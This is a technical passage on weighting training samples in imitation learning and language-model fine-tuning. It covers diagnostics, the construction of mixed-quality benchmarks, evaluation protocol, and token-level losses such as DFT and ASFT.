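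For classifiers, one can also change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to cross-entropy falling exponentially with the margin, a sample's distance from the boundary. Multiplying such a loss by 100 is equivalent to shifting the margin by 4.6, which becomes negligible as margins grow. They propose a loss that falls only as 1/margin. If two samples lie in perpendicular directions and one has eight times the weight of the other, it ends up with twice the margin under this loss, however long training continues.

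They tested this on photographs of faces and on a set with ten times as many cats as dogs, training every network until it fit all its training data. With weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy, and raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased the gain. Discarding surplus samples from the larger groups was a strong baseline. The loss could suit a discriminator or a policy with discrete actions, but it does not apply to behavioral cloning with a squared loss.

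None of these experiments involved imitation learning. Many weighted robot policies have clearly beaten unweighted ones, so their networks had evidently not reached the point where weights stop mattering. A team can check its own policy by tracking the unweighted loss on its lowest-weighted training samples. If that loss falls to the level of the loss on the highest-weighted samples, the policy has learned the bad actions too.

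### A diagnostic routine

The checks below run from cheap to expensive, and the first three need no robot.

1. Compute the effective sample size for each batch, then for each source by adding up the weights within each trajectory, operator and dataset. A low value for batches but not for the whole dataset calls for larger batches, or for drawing samples in proportion to their weights. If 10,000 samples have an effective size of 3,000 but only two of ten operators have any real weight, the policy will copy those two people's habits. That is fine only if they are better than the other eight.

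2. Plot histograms of the weights at several points in training, with separate plots for each camera, operator and phase. A single narrow peak means nearly plain cloning. Spikes at both clipping limits suggest that the discriminator has saturated. If two cameras have very different histograms although the demonstrations look equally good, the weights probably follow the camera.

3. Apply the weights and the policy to good demonstrations that neither has trained on. If these get much lower weights than the expert set, the discriminator has memorised its examples. If they get high weights but the policy predicts their actions worse than an unweighted policy does, the weights are probably too concentrated. A few poor demonstrations are useful here as well, because a rule that gives everything a high weight would pass a test on good ones alone.

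4. Train two control policies, one with equal weights and one with the same weights shuffled at random among the samples. Shuffling preserves the histogram and the effective sample size but breaks the link with quality. If each trajectory has one weight, the team should shuffle whole trajectories.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The real weights beat both controls | The weights carry useful information |
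| Real and shuffled weights both beat equal weights | Uneven weighting helps by itself, as random weights did for Ren and colleagues, or the learning rate has changed |
| All three policies perform alike | The weights are too flat, the network has fitted everything, or there was little to gain |
| The real weights do worse than shuffled ones | The weights favour the wrong samples |
| Shuffled weights do worse than equal ones | Concentration has a cost, which the real weights have to outweigh |

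If the real weights outperform the first control, shuffling them only among samples from the same phase of the task can show whether they reflect more than the phase. If the policy does just as well with these shuffled weights, the benefit came from emphasizing certain phases, not from distinguishing good actions from bad ones.

5. Group similar states and compare each group's share of the data with its share of the weight. If dropped objects account for 5% of the samples but 0.1% of the weight, the policy will probably not learn to pick them up again. Dividing the weights by their average within each group restores the lost states and still favours the better actions in each. It also restores states that a good policy would never enter, so the team should apply it only to situations that the robot is likely to meet.

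Yoon and Seo's experiments show how much coverage can matter when conditions change. They added strong random noise to the states that four simulated robots observed, and varied the supplementary data. With only the best supplementary recordings, the average score was 8. Adding mediocre recordings raised it to 30, then data from an agent's training history to 38, and then random behaviour to 50. Each step added more data as well as more variety, so coverage may not explain all of the improvement. But a weighting rule that reduced the random recordings to almost nothing might have lost much of the last 12 points, even though its weights would have looked sensible on a histogram.

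## Building a fair test with mixed-quality data

Comparing weighting methods requires data of known quality, so most researchers deliberately mix good and bad demonstrations. How they build the mixture strongly affects which methods do well.

### The usual test sets

Many mixtures draw on D4RL, a public collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, made four kinds of dataset for the simulated robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d:

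- random: a million steps from an untrained policy
- medium: a million steps from a policy whose training they stopped early
- medium-replay: everything the learning agent recorded before it reached the medium level
- medium-expert: equal amounts of expert and worse data, two million steps in all

The other main source is robomimic, the benchmark of simulated robot arms that Guo and colleagues used. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people steer the arms remotely with smartphones. For most tasks, the "proficient-human" set has 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator. The "multi-human" set has 50 from each of six operators, two "better", two "okay" and two "worse".

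| Construction | Example | Composition | Quality is known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one training run | Pan and colleagues' harder test | 30,000 samples, about 10% from the final checkpoint | The source of each sample |
| Expert and random data | A Hopper setting in the code of Xu and colleagues | 200 expert and 2,000 random trajectories | The source of each trajectory |
| Replay buffer | Li and colleagues' full replay | 1 million samples, over 1,000 trajectories | The return of each trajectory |
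| Expert states with noisy actions | Li and colleagues' noisy expert | 10 clean and 5 noisy trajectories | Each sample |
| Scripted robot trajectories | The arm tasks used for CAIL | 200 trajectories, from nearly optimal to collisions | Each trajectory |
| Operators of different skill | robomimic's multi-human sets | 300 demonstrations from six people | Each operator's group |

A checkpoint mixture tests whether a method can find the samples that came from the better policy. A replay buffer contains many levels of skill, but weighting may add little, as happened with full replay. Noisy actions in expert states are a harder test, because the states alone should no longer reveal which samples are bad. When Li and colleagues plotted the states, however, good and bad samples overlapped heavily on Hopper and Walker2d but much less on Ant and HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues attribute the unweighted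 union's good results on Ant and HalfCheetah to this smaller overlap.

Scripts let a researcher choose the type and severity of each mistake. But scripted mistakes resemble one another more than human ones do, so a classifier may learn to recognise the script.

D4RL also has a kitchen dataset called "mixed", in which people performed various subtasks but no trajectory completes the whole task. A filter that keeps only complete successes would discard everything, so this dataset can be used to test whether a method can combine good parts of different trajectories.

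Synthetic mixtures remain common. Pan and colleagues (2026) used two checkpoints per robot, and *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) combined one expert trajectory of 1,000 steps with 10,000 random steps.

A dataset's name is not enough to identify it. In the original D4RL paper, the medium-replay sets have 200,920 steps for Hopper, 101,000 for HalfCheetah and 100,930 for Walker2d. The version 2 files listed in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) have 402,000, 202,000 and 302,000 steps, respectively. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists 1.2 million steps for version 0 of Hopper's medium-expert set, too few to include a million each from the medium and expert policies. An unusual mix might partly explain why plain cloning scored 112 on that set in Fu and colleagues' tests, compared with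 36 on the medium-expert set for HalfCheetah and 6 on the one for Walker2d.

Papers should therefore state each dataset's version, number of steps and number of trajectories. *Minari* (2026), a newer library, hosts 338 datasets, including 31 from D4RL, and publishes these statistics for each one. It also publishes the scripts that generated the data, so researchers can make new variants with different policies or random seeds.

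### Trajectories are not samples

The Hopper setting with 200 expert and 2,000 random trajectories looks like a 1:10 mixture. But random Hopper trajectories, as in the DWBC experiments, last only about 22 steps, while D4RL's expert ones average 973, according to the counts in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023). On HalfCheetah, every episode runs for 1,000 steps. The same recipe would give very different mixtures on the two robots:

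| Robot | Expert samples | Random samples | Expert share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 200 × 973 = 194,600 | 2,000 × 22 = 44,000 | 82% |
| HalfCheetah | 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 | 2,000 × 1,000 = 2,000,000 | 9% |

Behavioral cloning averages over samples, and random trajectories on Hopper are much shorter than expert ones. With 200 expert and 2,000 random trajectories, more than four fifths of the training data would therefore be expert data. A 1:10 ratio of expert to random samples needs only four or five expert trajectories for the same 2,000 random ones. Keeping all 200 expert trajectories would take about 88,000 random ones, roughly twice as many as D4RL's million random steps contain.

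Hopper's medium-expert set is split evenly by samples, but it contains about 1,027 expert trajectories and 2,186 medium ones, so experts supply only 32% of the trajectories. The "expert share" is therefore 50% for a method that weights samples and 32% for one that weights whole trajectories.

Human data is skewed towards slower operators because their demonstrations contain more samples. For robomimic's can-moving task, Mandlekar and colleagues report average lengths of 143 steps for the better operators, 181 for the okay ones and 304 for the worse ones. The worse operators recorded a third of the demonstrations but supplied 48% of the samples.

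### Why synthetic mixtures flatter weighting

A half-trained policy moves differently from a fully trained one, so the two soon reach different states. A discriminator can then give the bad samples low weights by recognising the states, without having learned which actions are good. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) similarly argues that discriminator-based methods measure only the similarity between expert and non-expert states. Pan and colleagues classified over 99.9% of samples correctly, but this may be because the two policies behind the data were easy to tell apart. Random data should be even easier to tell apart from expert data. The D4RL random sets in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* average between about 0 and 6 on a scale where the expert gets 100.

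A clumsy operator and a skilled one both reach for the can, grasp it and carry it to the same bin. Suppose the skilled operator needs 143 steps, and the clumsy one takes those same 143 plus 161 steps of hesitation and failed grasps. Then 47% of the clumsy operator's 304 steps are useful. A method that gives the whole demonstration a low weight loses those useful steps, and a test that counts every step from this operator as bad would score the method higher for losing them.

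Source labels can be wrong for machine data too. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) lists returns from 316 to 3,222 within Hopper's medium set, with an average of 1,422. The best trajectory in that set is about as good as D4RL's reference expert, but a test based on source labels would count giving it a high weight as a mistake.

Mandlekar and colleagues found a large gap between machine and human data when they compared plain cloning with BCQ, an offline reinforcement-learning method that uses rewards to learn which kinds of recorded action to prefer. Most of the checkpoints that generated their machine data never succeeded, while the last few succeeded in 70–80% of attempts.

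| Data | Plain cloning | BCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, 5 checkpoints | 65.3% | 91.3% |
| Moving a can, 13 checkpoints | 64.7% | 75.3% |
| Moving a can, six people | 86.0% | 62.7% |
| Placing a square nut, six people | 52.7% | 14.0% |

BCQ isn't a method for weighting demonstrations. It also had 3,900 trajectories of the can task from checkpoints but only 300 from people, so the two datasets differ in size as well as source. Still, we can't assume that a method that exploits differences in quality between checkpoints will also exploit those between people.

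Another of their datasets, Can-Paired, removes some of the confusion. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the operator puts the can in the right bin. In the other, the operator picks it up in much the same way but throws it out of the robot's reach, so only the second half of that demonstration is bad. A policy with a memory of recent steps succeeded almost every time when trained on 100 good demonstrations of this task, but only 70% of the time when trained on Can-Paired. BCQ reached 45% on Can-Paired, below plain cloning's 64%. Weighting methods should be able to close most of the gap between training on Can-Paired and training on good demonstrations alone, and the dataset is small enough for a quick first test.

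A middle option is to let a worse policy take over from the expert for short random stretches of an episode. Every sample then has a known source, good and bad moments occur in the same trajectory, and the data includes the expert's recoveries. The mistakes still come from a machine, so this data can supplement human data but not replace it.

### Reading a normalised score

Returns on different robots are not comparable, so most papers rescale them. The D4RL formula is

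normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Fu and colleagues measure the random return over 100 episodes of uniformly random actions. For the three running and hopping robots, their expert is a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

The same return can produce different normalized scores, depending on the reference policies. Li and colleagues' cloned Hopper policy earned 2,468. Their random policy earned −20 and their expert earned 3,589, so the score is 100 × 2,488/3,609, or 69. With D4RL's reference expert, which earned 3,234, the score would be 76. Many papers claim improvements of less than seven points, so a table should never combine scores that use different reference policies.

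Normalized scores can exceed 100. The trajectories in D4RL's Hopper expert set have an average return of 3,511, which is a score of about 109. Judging whether weighting helped requires comparing the scores with and without it. For robot arms, the success rate is usually clearer than a normalized score.

### A protocol for comparing methods

A single mixture can favour one method by accident, so a fair comparison varies both the share of bad data and how bad it is. Five shares (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the samples) and three sources (random, mediocre and nearly expert) make 13 different mixtures, since the source doesn't matter at 0%. The mixture without bad data shows how much weighting hurts performance when it isn't needed. The researcher should first keep the good data fixed and add bad data, then repeat a few mixtures with the total size fixed. If only the total size were fixed, a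 drop in performance could come from having more bad samples or from having fewer good ones.

Each mixture needs four baselines: cloning the expert set alone, cloning the unweighted union, an oracle filter that uses the true quality labels to remove the bad data, and the method's own weights after shuffling. It is tempting to treat the oracle filter as an upper limit. On robomimic's square-nut task, Mandlekar and colleagues' results show that it need not be one:

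| Training data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations, better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The same plus 100 from worse operators | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 200 from one proficient operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Removing the worse operators' data improves plain cloning by 12 points but worsens the policy with memory by 7. A weighting method tested only with plain cloning might therefore solve a problem that a better policy network doesn't have. Researchers should test at least one strong network and include a row like the last one to show what the same amount of good data would achieve.

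All methods should have the same supervision. If one uses an expert trajectory, the policies trained on the union and on expert data alone should use it too. If one uses the true share of good data, as Pan and colleagues' method did, others that can use this number should get it as well. Some labels can't be converted fairly, as when CAIL's evaluation turned rankings into confidence scores for 2IWIL. It is then better to give each method the same amount of annotation time for the labels it was designed to use. Another baseline should use that time to record more good demonstrations, because a team could always do that instead.

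Three training runs are too few to detect most of the differences in this field. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side with three runs, 1.2 with five, and 0.7 with ten. Each success rate in the table above comes from three runs, and the 95% interval for the 7-point gain from adding the worse operators' demonstrations is about −6 to 20 points. Repeated tests of one trained policy can't replace additional runs, and neither can several checkpoints from the same run, because they share a random seed. If the budget is tight, it is usually better to test fewer mixtures than to use fewer seeds. All methods should also be tested from the same starting positions, which removes some noise from the comparison.

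### Tuning without looking at the answer

A team with a real robot can't test hundreds of settings, so a benchmark that allows this will overstate how well a method would work in practice. Fu and colleagues recommend tuning on one group of tasks and reporting results on another. For example, researchers can choose the temperature, clip and assumed positive share on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, then use the same values on Hopper and Ant. Every method, including the baselines, should get the same number of tuning attempts.

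Choosing the checkpoint is also a form of tuning. Mandlekar and colleagues evaluated each policy many times during training and reported its best success rate. When they instead used the final checkpoint, or the one with the lowest loss on held-out data, performance fell by 10% to 100% of the best value.

Part of that gap is luck. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 70% at all 40 checkpoints, and each checkpoint is tested on 50 episodes. The best of the 40 results will be about 83% on average. This bias is larger for methods whose results fluctuate more, so it doesn't cancel when methods are compared. Setting a rule in advance, such as averaging the last ten evaluations as Li and colleagues do, avoids it. If a researcher does pick the best checkpoint, retesting it on fresh episodes at least removes this bias from the reported number.

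### Scoring the weights separately

A paper should report the rank correlation between weight and true quality as well as the final policy's return, because the return doesn't show whether the weights were right. A policy can improve because the weights act as a higher learning rate. It can also fall far short of the optimum with nearly perfect labels, as Pan and colleagues' policy did on HalfCheetah.

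The source label is a poor measure of true quality, for the reasons above. In a simulator, researchers can measure quality better by resetting to a recorded state, taking the recorded action, and letting an expert policy finish the task. They then compare the return with what the expert earns from the same state by itself, and the difference is the return lost by taking that one action. Averaging over several attempts reduces the noise, and a few thousand randomly chosen samples are enough. The method requires an expert that can handle the states that poor demonstrators reach.

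The correlation should be reported both for the whole dataset and within each source. If a method gives a weight of 1 to every sample from the final checkpoint and 0 to all others, the overall correlation will be high, but the correlation within each checkpoint will be undefined because the weights there never vary. Such a method has learned to recognise which policy produced a sample, so it could not separate good moments from bad ones in data from a single human operator.

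## Weighting examples and tokens in language-model fine-tuning

A pretrained language model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioral cloning applied to language models, teaches it to do so from example responses. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. The standard loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token in the example response. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the expert's token distribution to the model's.

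Language-model fine-tuning differs from robotics in two ways that affect the weights. Passages longer than a few words rarely repeat, so the data rarely contain two actions for the same state, and the weights act mainly through parameters shared across texts. The model has also been pretrained on a large amount of text, so the probabilities it assigns are some evidence of whether an example is plausible.

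A weight can apply to a whole example or to a single token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts both in one objective. With u for the weight of example i and w for the weight of token t in it, the objective is

loss = −Σ_i u_i · Σ_t w_t · log p_t

Suppose a 300-token solution to a maths problem contains one mistake, 7 × 8 = 54. Giving the whole example a weight of 0 removes the mistake from training along with the other 299 tokens, most of them useful. Giving only the "54" a weight of 0 would keep the rest. But people don't label single tokens, so token weights nearly always come from a model's predictions.

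### Selecting examples by quality score

Early work on data quality used hard filters on whole examples. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on only 1,000 carefully curated examples and got competitive results on a wide range of prompts. It also reports that curating the examples took a lot of mental effort and that the model was less robust than commercial ones.

*AlpaGasus* (2023) used ChatGPT instead of a human curator to score the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, and kept about 9,000. Three people then compared two 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, one trained on the filtered data and the other on the full dataset. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) scores examples for complexity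 as well as quality, and also selects for diversity. Its DEITA models matched or beat open models trained on ten times as many examples.

OpenChat's method, C-RLFT (2023), weights each conversation by its source, so it needs no scores for individual examples. Conversations with GPT-4 get more weight than those with the weaker GPT-3.5, and each prompt includes a label for its source. Because of the label, the two sources never share a state, so the weights would cancel in a tabular policy. They still matter in a neural network, but much of the benefit may come from the label, which lets users always request GPT-4-style answers.

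ScaleBiO and SEAL, both from 2024, learn weights through the bilevel approach that CAIL uses with rankings. ScaleBiO learns one weight for each data source, and SEAL learns to rank individual examples so that fine-tuning does not make the model less safe. Both use a small trusted dataset instead of a rater, so the weights can reflect only what that dataset covers. *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026) also uses gradients to estimate how much each example contributes, but it applies the weights in reinforcement learning rather than in cloning.

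### Length and style in quality scores

A language model's score rates how good a response looks, which may differ from whether it is correct. Length is the best-known confounder. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2024 that training on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from datasets such as Alpaca produced models that automatic judges preferred to those trained on more elaborate selections, including that of AlpaGasus. Either long responses teach more, or the judges favor length. The second explanation is plausible because AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model compares responses, needed a length-controlled version to correct for this preference.

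The human votes for AlpaGasus are better evidence than an automatic comparison, because ChatGPT selected the training data and a similar model used as a judge might be biased toward the same kinds of answers. But people can also prefer a long, confident answer to a correct one, and the votes don't measure correctness separately.

If the loss is averaged over all tokens, long responses get more weight, as slow operators' longer demonstrations do in robot data. A quality score that favours length increases that weight further. Dividing each example's loss by its number of tokens removes the extra weight that comes from averaging, but not the extra weight from the score.

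Selection can also make data too uniform. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that high benchmark scores after fine-tuning can reflect simpler or more homogeneous data and do not reliably predict how much a model will gain from later reinforcement learning. In some cases, the model that scored higher after fine-tuning was substantially worse after reinforcement learning. A team that uses these scores to choose a data filter could therefore pick the wrong one.

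A team can test whether a quality score measures correctness by changing one number in each of 50 correct responses, without changing its length or style. If the scores hardly fall, they do not measure correctness. Adding a paragraph of filler to the same 50 responses tests whether length raises the score. In mathematics and programming, the team can check answers or run tests instead, and use the quality score only to choose among correct responses.

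### Why filtered fine-tuning resembles reinforcement learning

Filtering by correctness has a theoretical justification as well. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that a reference model produced the responses and that a filter kept the successful ones. Let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let P and P_ref be the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to a whole response. By importance sampling, the new model's expected reward is the average of (P/P_ref) · R over the reference model's responses. Since x ≥ 1 + log x for every positive x, it follows that

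expected reward ≥ average over the reference model's responses of R · log P, plus a constant

Failed responses contribute nothing because their reward R is 0. The remaining terms equal the ordinary fine-tuning objective on the filtered data, multiplied by the share of responses that passed the filter. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises.

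The bound becomes looser as the new model moves away from the reference. When P equals P_ref, the two sides of the inequality are equal, but if the new model makes a response ten times as likely, the bound counts it as 1 + log 10, or 3.3, instead of 10. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each response by Q/P_ref, where Q is a distribution they can choose. The bound is tightest when Q is the current model, but the weights then vary too much, so they keep Q closer to the reference. Their method, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), gives more weight to successful responses that have become more likely under the model since training began. If the data have graded scores instead of success labels, a response counts once for every threshold its score exceeds.

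A model can perform well even when the bound is loose. A tabular policy that copies only successful responses earns the full reward on every prompt in the filtered data, so a tighter bound could not improve it there. The argument for iw-SFT therefore depends on prompts outside the data, and the bound guarantees nothing about those.

The weights are also sensitive to length, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the model now makes each token 1% more likely than the reference did, a 50-token response has a ratio of 1.6 and a 500-token response has a ratio of 145. Without smoothing or clipping, a few long responses would dominate training.

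Qin and Springenberg report that iw-SFT scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 percentage points each, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They say this is better than standard fine-tuning on the same data. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried iw-SFT on a much weaker model, LLaMA-2-7B, in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. It did no better than plain fine-tuning, averaging 33.0% against 33.4% on medical questions and 25.7% against 26.4% on programming problems. It also took 8.3 hours instead of about half an hour.

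Other work treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as different ways of weighting responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) weights each response by its reward if the reward is positive and by zero otherwise. Ordinary fine-tuning is the case in which every positive reward is 1. Removing failures keeps training stable but also keeps the model close to whatever produced the data. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that when rewards are binary, GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, amounts to weighted supervised learning on both successes and failures. On this view, much of what reinforcement learning adds comes from using failures and fresh responses.

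### Multiplying each token's loss by its own probability

In Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025, *On the Generalization of SFT*) multiply the loss on each token by p, the model's current probability of that token. They treat this weight as a constant when computing the gradient, so training cannot lower the loss by changing the weight. The method requires no reward or rater to set the weights.

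Wu, Zhou and colleagues rewrite fine-tuning as reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. In this form, a response that matches the example earns a reward of one divided by its probability, and any other response earns 0. If the model would produce the example once in a thousand attempts, the reward is 1,000. They blame such large rewards for unstable training and poor generalisation, and multiplying by the probability cancels them. This argument motivates the weight but doesn't establish that it is better, because fine-tuning trains on the examples directly and so avoids the noise that such rewards would cause if responses were sampled.

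For each possible token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the standard loss gives a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to that token's logit. DFT multiplies this gradient by p, which makes it p(1 − p).

| Probability of the correct token | Push with the standard loss | Push with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
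| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

In standard fine-tuning, the gradient on a target token's logit is about ten times as large when the model gives the token a probability of 0.01 as when it gives it 0.9. With DFT, the gradient at 0.01 is only about a ninth of the gradient at 0.9, and no larger than the gradient at 0.99. If only that token's logit changed, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.5 in small steps would take about 19 times as many steps with DFT as with standard fine-tuning. Starting from 0.0001, it would take almost 1,000 times as many.

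Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that DFT is essentially the same as using −p as the loss, which maximises the expected share of tokens the model gets right. When a state recurs, −p is lowest if the model always picks the most common next token, so DFT sharpens the model much as BCND sharpens a robot's policy.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of maths problems. The table shows their average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

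| Model | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

Li, Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four of these models with −p and got nearly the same numbers, so the gains don't depend on one group's code. Part of the gains may come from how both groups tested the models. Wu, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem at random from the model's full distribution. If a model has a 1% chance at every token of making an error that ruins the solution, only about 5% of its 300-token solutions will avoid one. DFT sharpens the distribution, which makes such errors rarer even if the model is no better at mathematics. A test in which both models always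 choose their most probable token would separate this effect from any improvement in mathematics.

DFT also helped when whole examples were filtered first. Wu, Zhou and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Standard fine-tuning on these responses reached 24.0% and DFT reached 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO.

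Weights have to be applied to individual tokens. Weighting each example by the probability of its whole response left accuracy at 15.8%, slightly below that of the untrained model. This probability shrinks rapidly with length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 300-token response has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹, and a 200-token response gets about five billion times the weight. Rescaling the probability to remove this dependence on length raised accuracy only to 17.2%.

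### Strong and weak base models

DFT uses the model's own confidence to weight the training data, so it should fail on subjects that the model's earlier training barely covered. Wu, Zhou and colleagues themselves found such a case with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. Accuracy was 31.2% before fine-tuning, 36.6% after standard fine-tuning and 30.1% after DFT.

Li, Qiu and colleagues studied this systematically. They measured how much a model already knew by the average probability it gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The letter puzzles in the last row require the model to read words drawn with keyboard characters, which rarely appear in its earlier training data.

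| Task and model | Average probability before fine-tuning | Standard loss | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

On the puzzles, training with −p did worse than no training. It lowered a measure of similarity between the model's answer and the right one from 45 to 10, while standard fine-tuning raised it to 82. In medicine, the two losses gave scores less than two points apart for all four models tested.

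"Strong" here means that the model already assigns high probability to the text of the examples. LLaMA-3.1-8B solved under 1% of the mathematics problems before fine-tuning, but it predicted the worked solutions well enough for the loss −p to help. Before choosing a loss, a team can therefore measure the average probability the model assigns to the team's own data. This measurement requires no labels or training.

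In the same experiments, Li, Qiu and colleagues compared soft weights with a hard filter that kept the standard loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. Over the four mathematics models, the filter averaged 24.8% and −p averaged 24.7%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the harm from the standard loss came from the least probable tenth of the tokens, and training on only the most probable tenth worked best. The benefit therefore seems to come more from removing the least probable tokens than from the exact shape of the weight.

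Which loss works better also depends on model size. In general instruction tuning, the standard loss did better with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while −p did better with a 14-billion-parameter one. These comparisons used AlpacaEval, so the length or style of the responses may have affected them. The mathematics results don't have this weakness, and there the advantage of −p grew steadily from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

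Li, Qiu and colleagues also prove that the loss −p reduces errors faster than the standard loss for a strong model and more slowly for a weak one. The theorem compares the two only at the first instant of training, in a simplified setting, and assumes that a weak model's predictions are uniform. It explains why the ranking can reverse, but not at what model strength this happens.

Other results mostly fit the pattern. DFT raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised in programming, from 57.8% to 62.3% on a benchmark covering several programming languages, while standard fine-tuning left it at 57.6%. Zhu, Su and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning did better on LLaMA-2-7B, an older general model, scoring 26.4% against 19.8% for DFT on a different set of programming problems.

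### Anchoring the model

Zhu, Su and colleagues attribute DFT's failures to drift. Tokens that become more probable gain weight, which makes them more probable still, and the model ends up learning from a shrinking part of the data. Their remedy, anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), adds to DFT's loss a penalty of 0.05 times the KL divergence from the original model to the current one. The penalty is large where the current model gives a very low probability to a token that was likely under the original model.

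LLaMA-2-7B was trained on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on NuminaMath. Some of the printed averages for mathematics do not match the individual scores, so the table gives averages recomputed from those scores.

| Training | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 31.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Standard | 33.4% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
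| Standard with anchor | 31.0% | 31.9% | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| DFT with anchor (ASFT) | 42.0% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

The anchor makes a large difference in medicine with little data. But the paper gives two results for DFT in that setting, 29.2% and 26.0%, so a gap of a few points, such as the one between DFT and ASFT in mathematics with 10,000 examples, could be chance. It is also unclear why DFT alone and the anchor alone each score below the untrained model while the two together gain more than ten points. Preventing drift would explain recovering to the level of standard fine-tuning, but not beating it by almost nine points. With 100,000 medical examples, DFT beat standard fine-tuning without an anchor, which would make sense if DFT learns unfamiliar tokens slowly and needed more steps.

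ASFT took 24% longer than standard fine-tuning and used 88 gigabytes of memory instead of 39, because the original model has to stay loaded. A version of ASFT that trains only a small set of added parameters used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5% in medicine. DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method, scored 42.3% there but took about 33 times as long as ASFT.

*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a vendor's own account, describes fine-tuning a model with 744 billion parameters by DFT with an anchor. To save computation, the anchor's penalty is calculated only from the probability of the token in the example. The penalty is 0.1 · (v − 1 − log v), where v is the original model's probability of that token divided by the current model's. It is zero when the probability has not changed and rises when the probability moves in either direction, so it also resists learning the example. A token that started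 at 1% would, taken by itself, stop at about 1.1%, because beyond that point the anchor lowers the probability more strongly than DFT, with its small weight, raises it. Any token that starts below 2.5% gets stuck in the same way. With ASFT's penalty, which compares the full distributions, the token that started at 1% would rise to about 95%. Training on related examples may raise a token's probability enough to get it unstuck, but a team that uses the single-token penalty should check whether its model learns rare names and terms.

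An anchor to the original model always leaves the result somewhere between that model and the data. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proposes a moving anchor. In each round, the target mixes the current model with the distribution that ordinary fine-tuning aims for. If that distribution makes up 10% of the mixture and the model fits each target exactly, at most about 12% of the original KL divergence between the model and that distribution remains after 20 rounds. The end point is then the same as for ordinary fine-tuning, so a moving anchor makes the path smoother but does not protect the model from errors in the examples.

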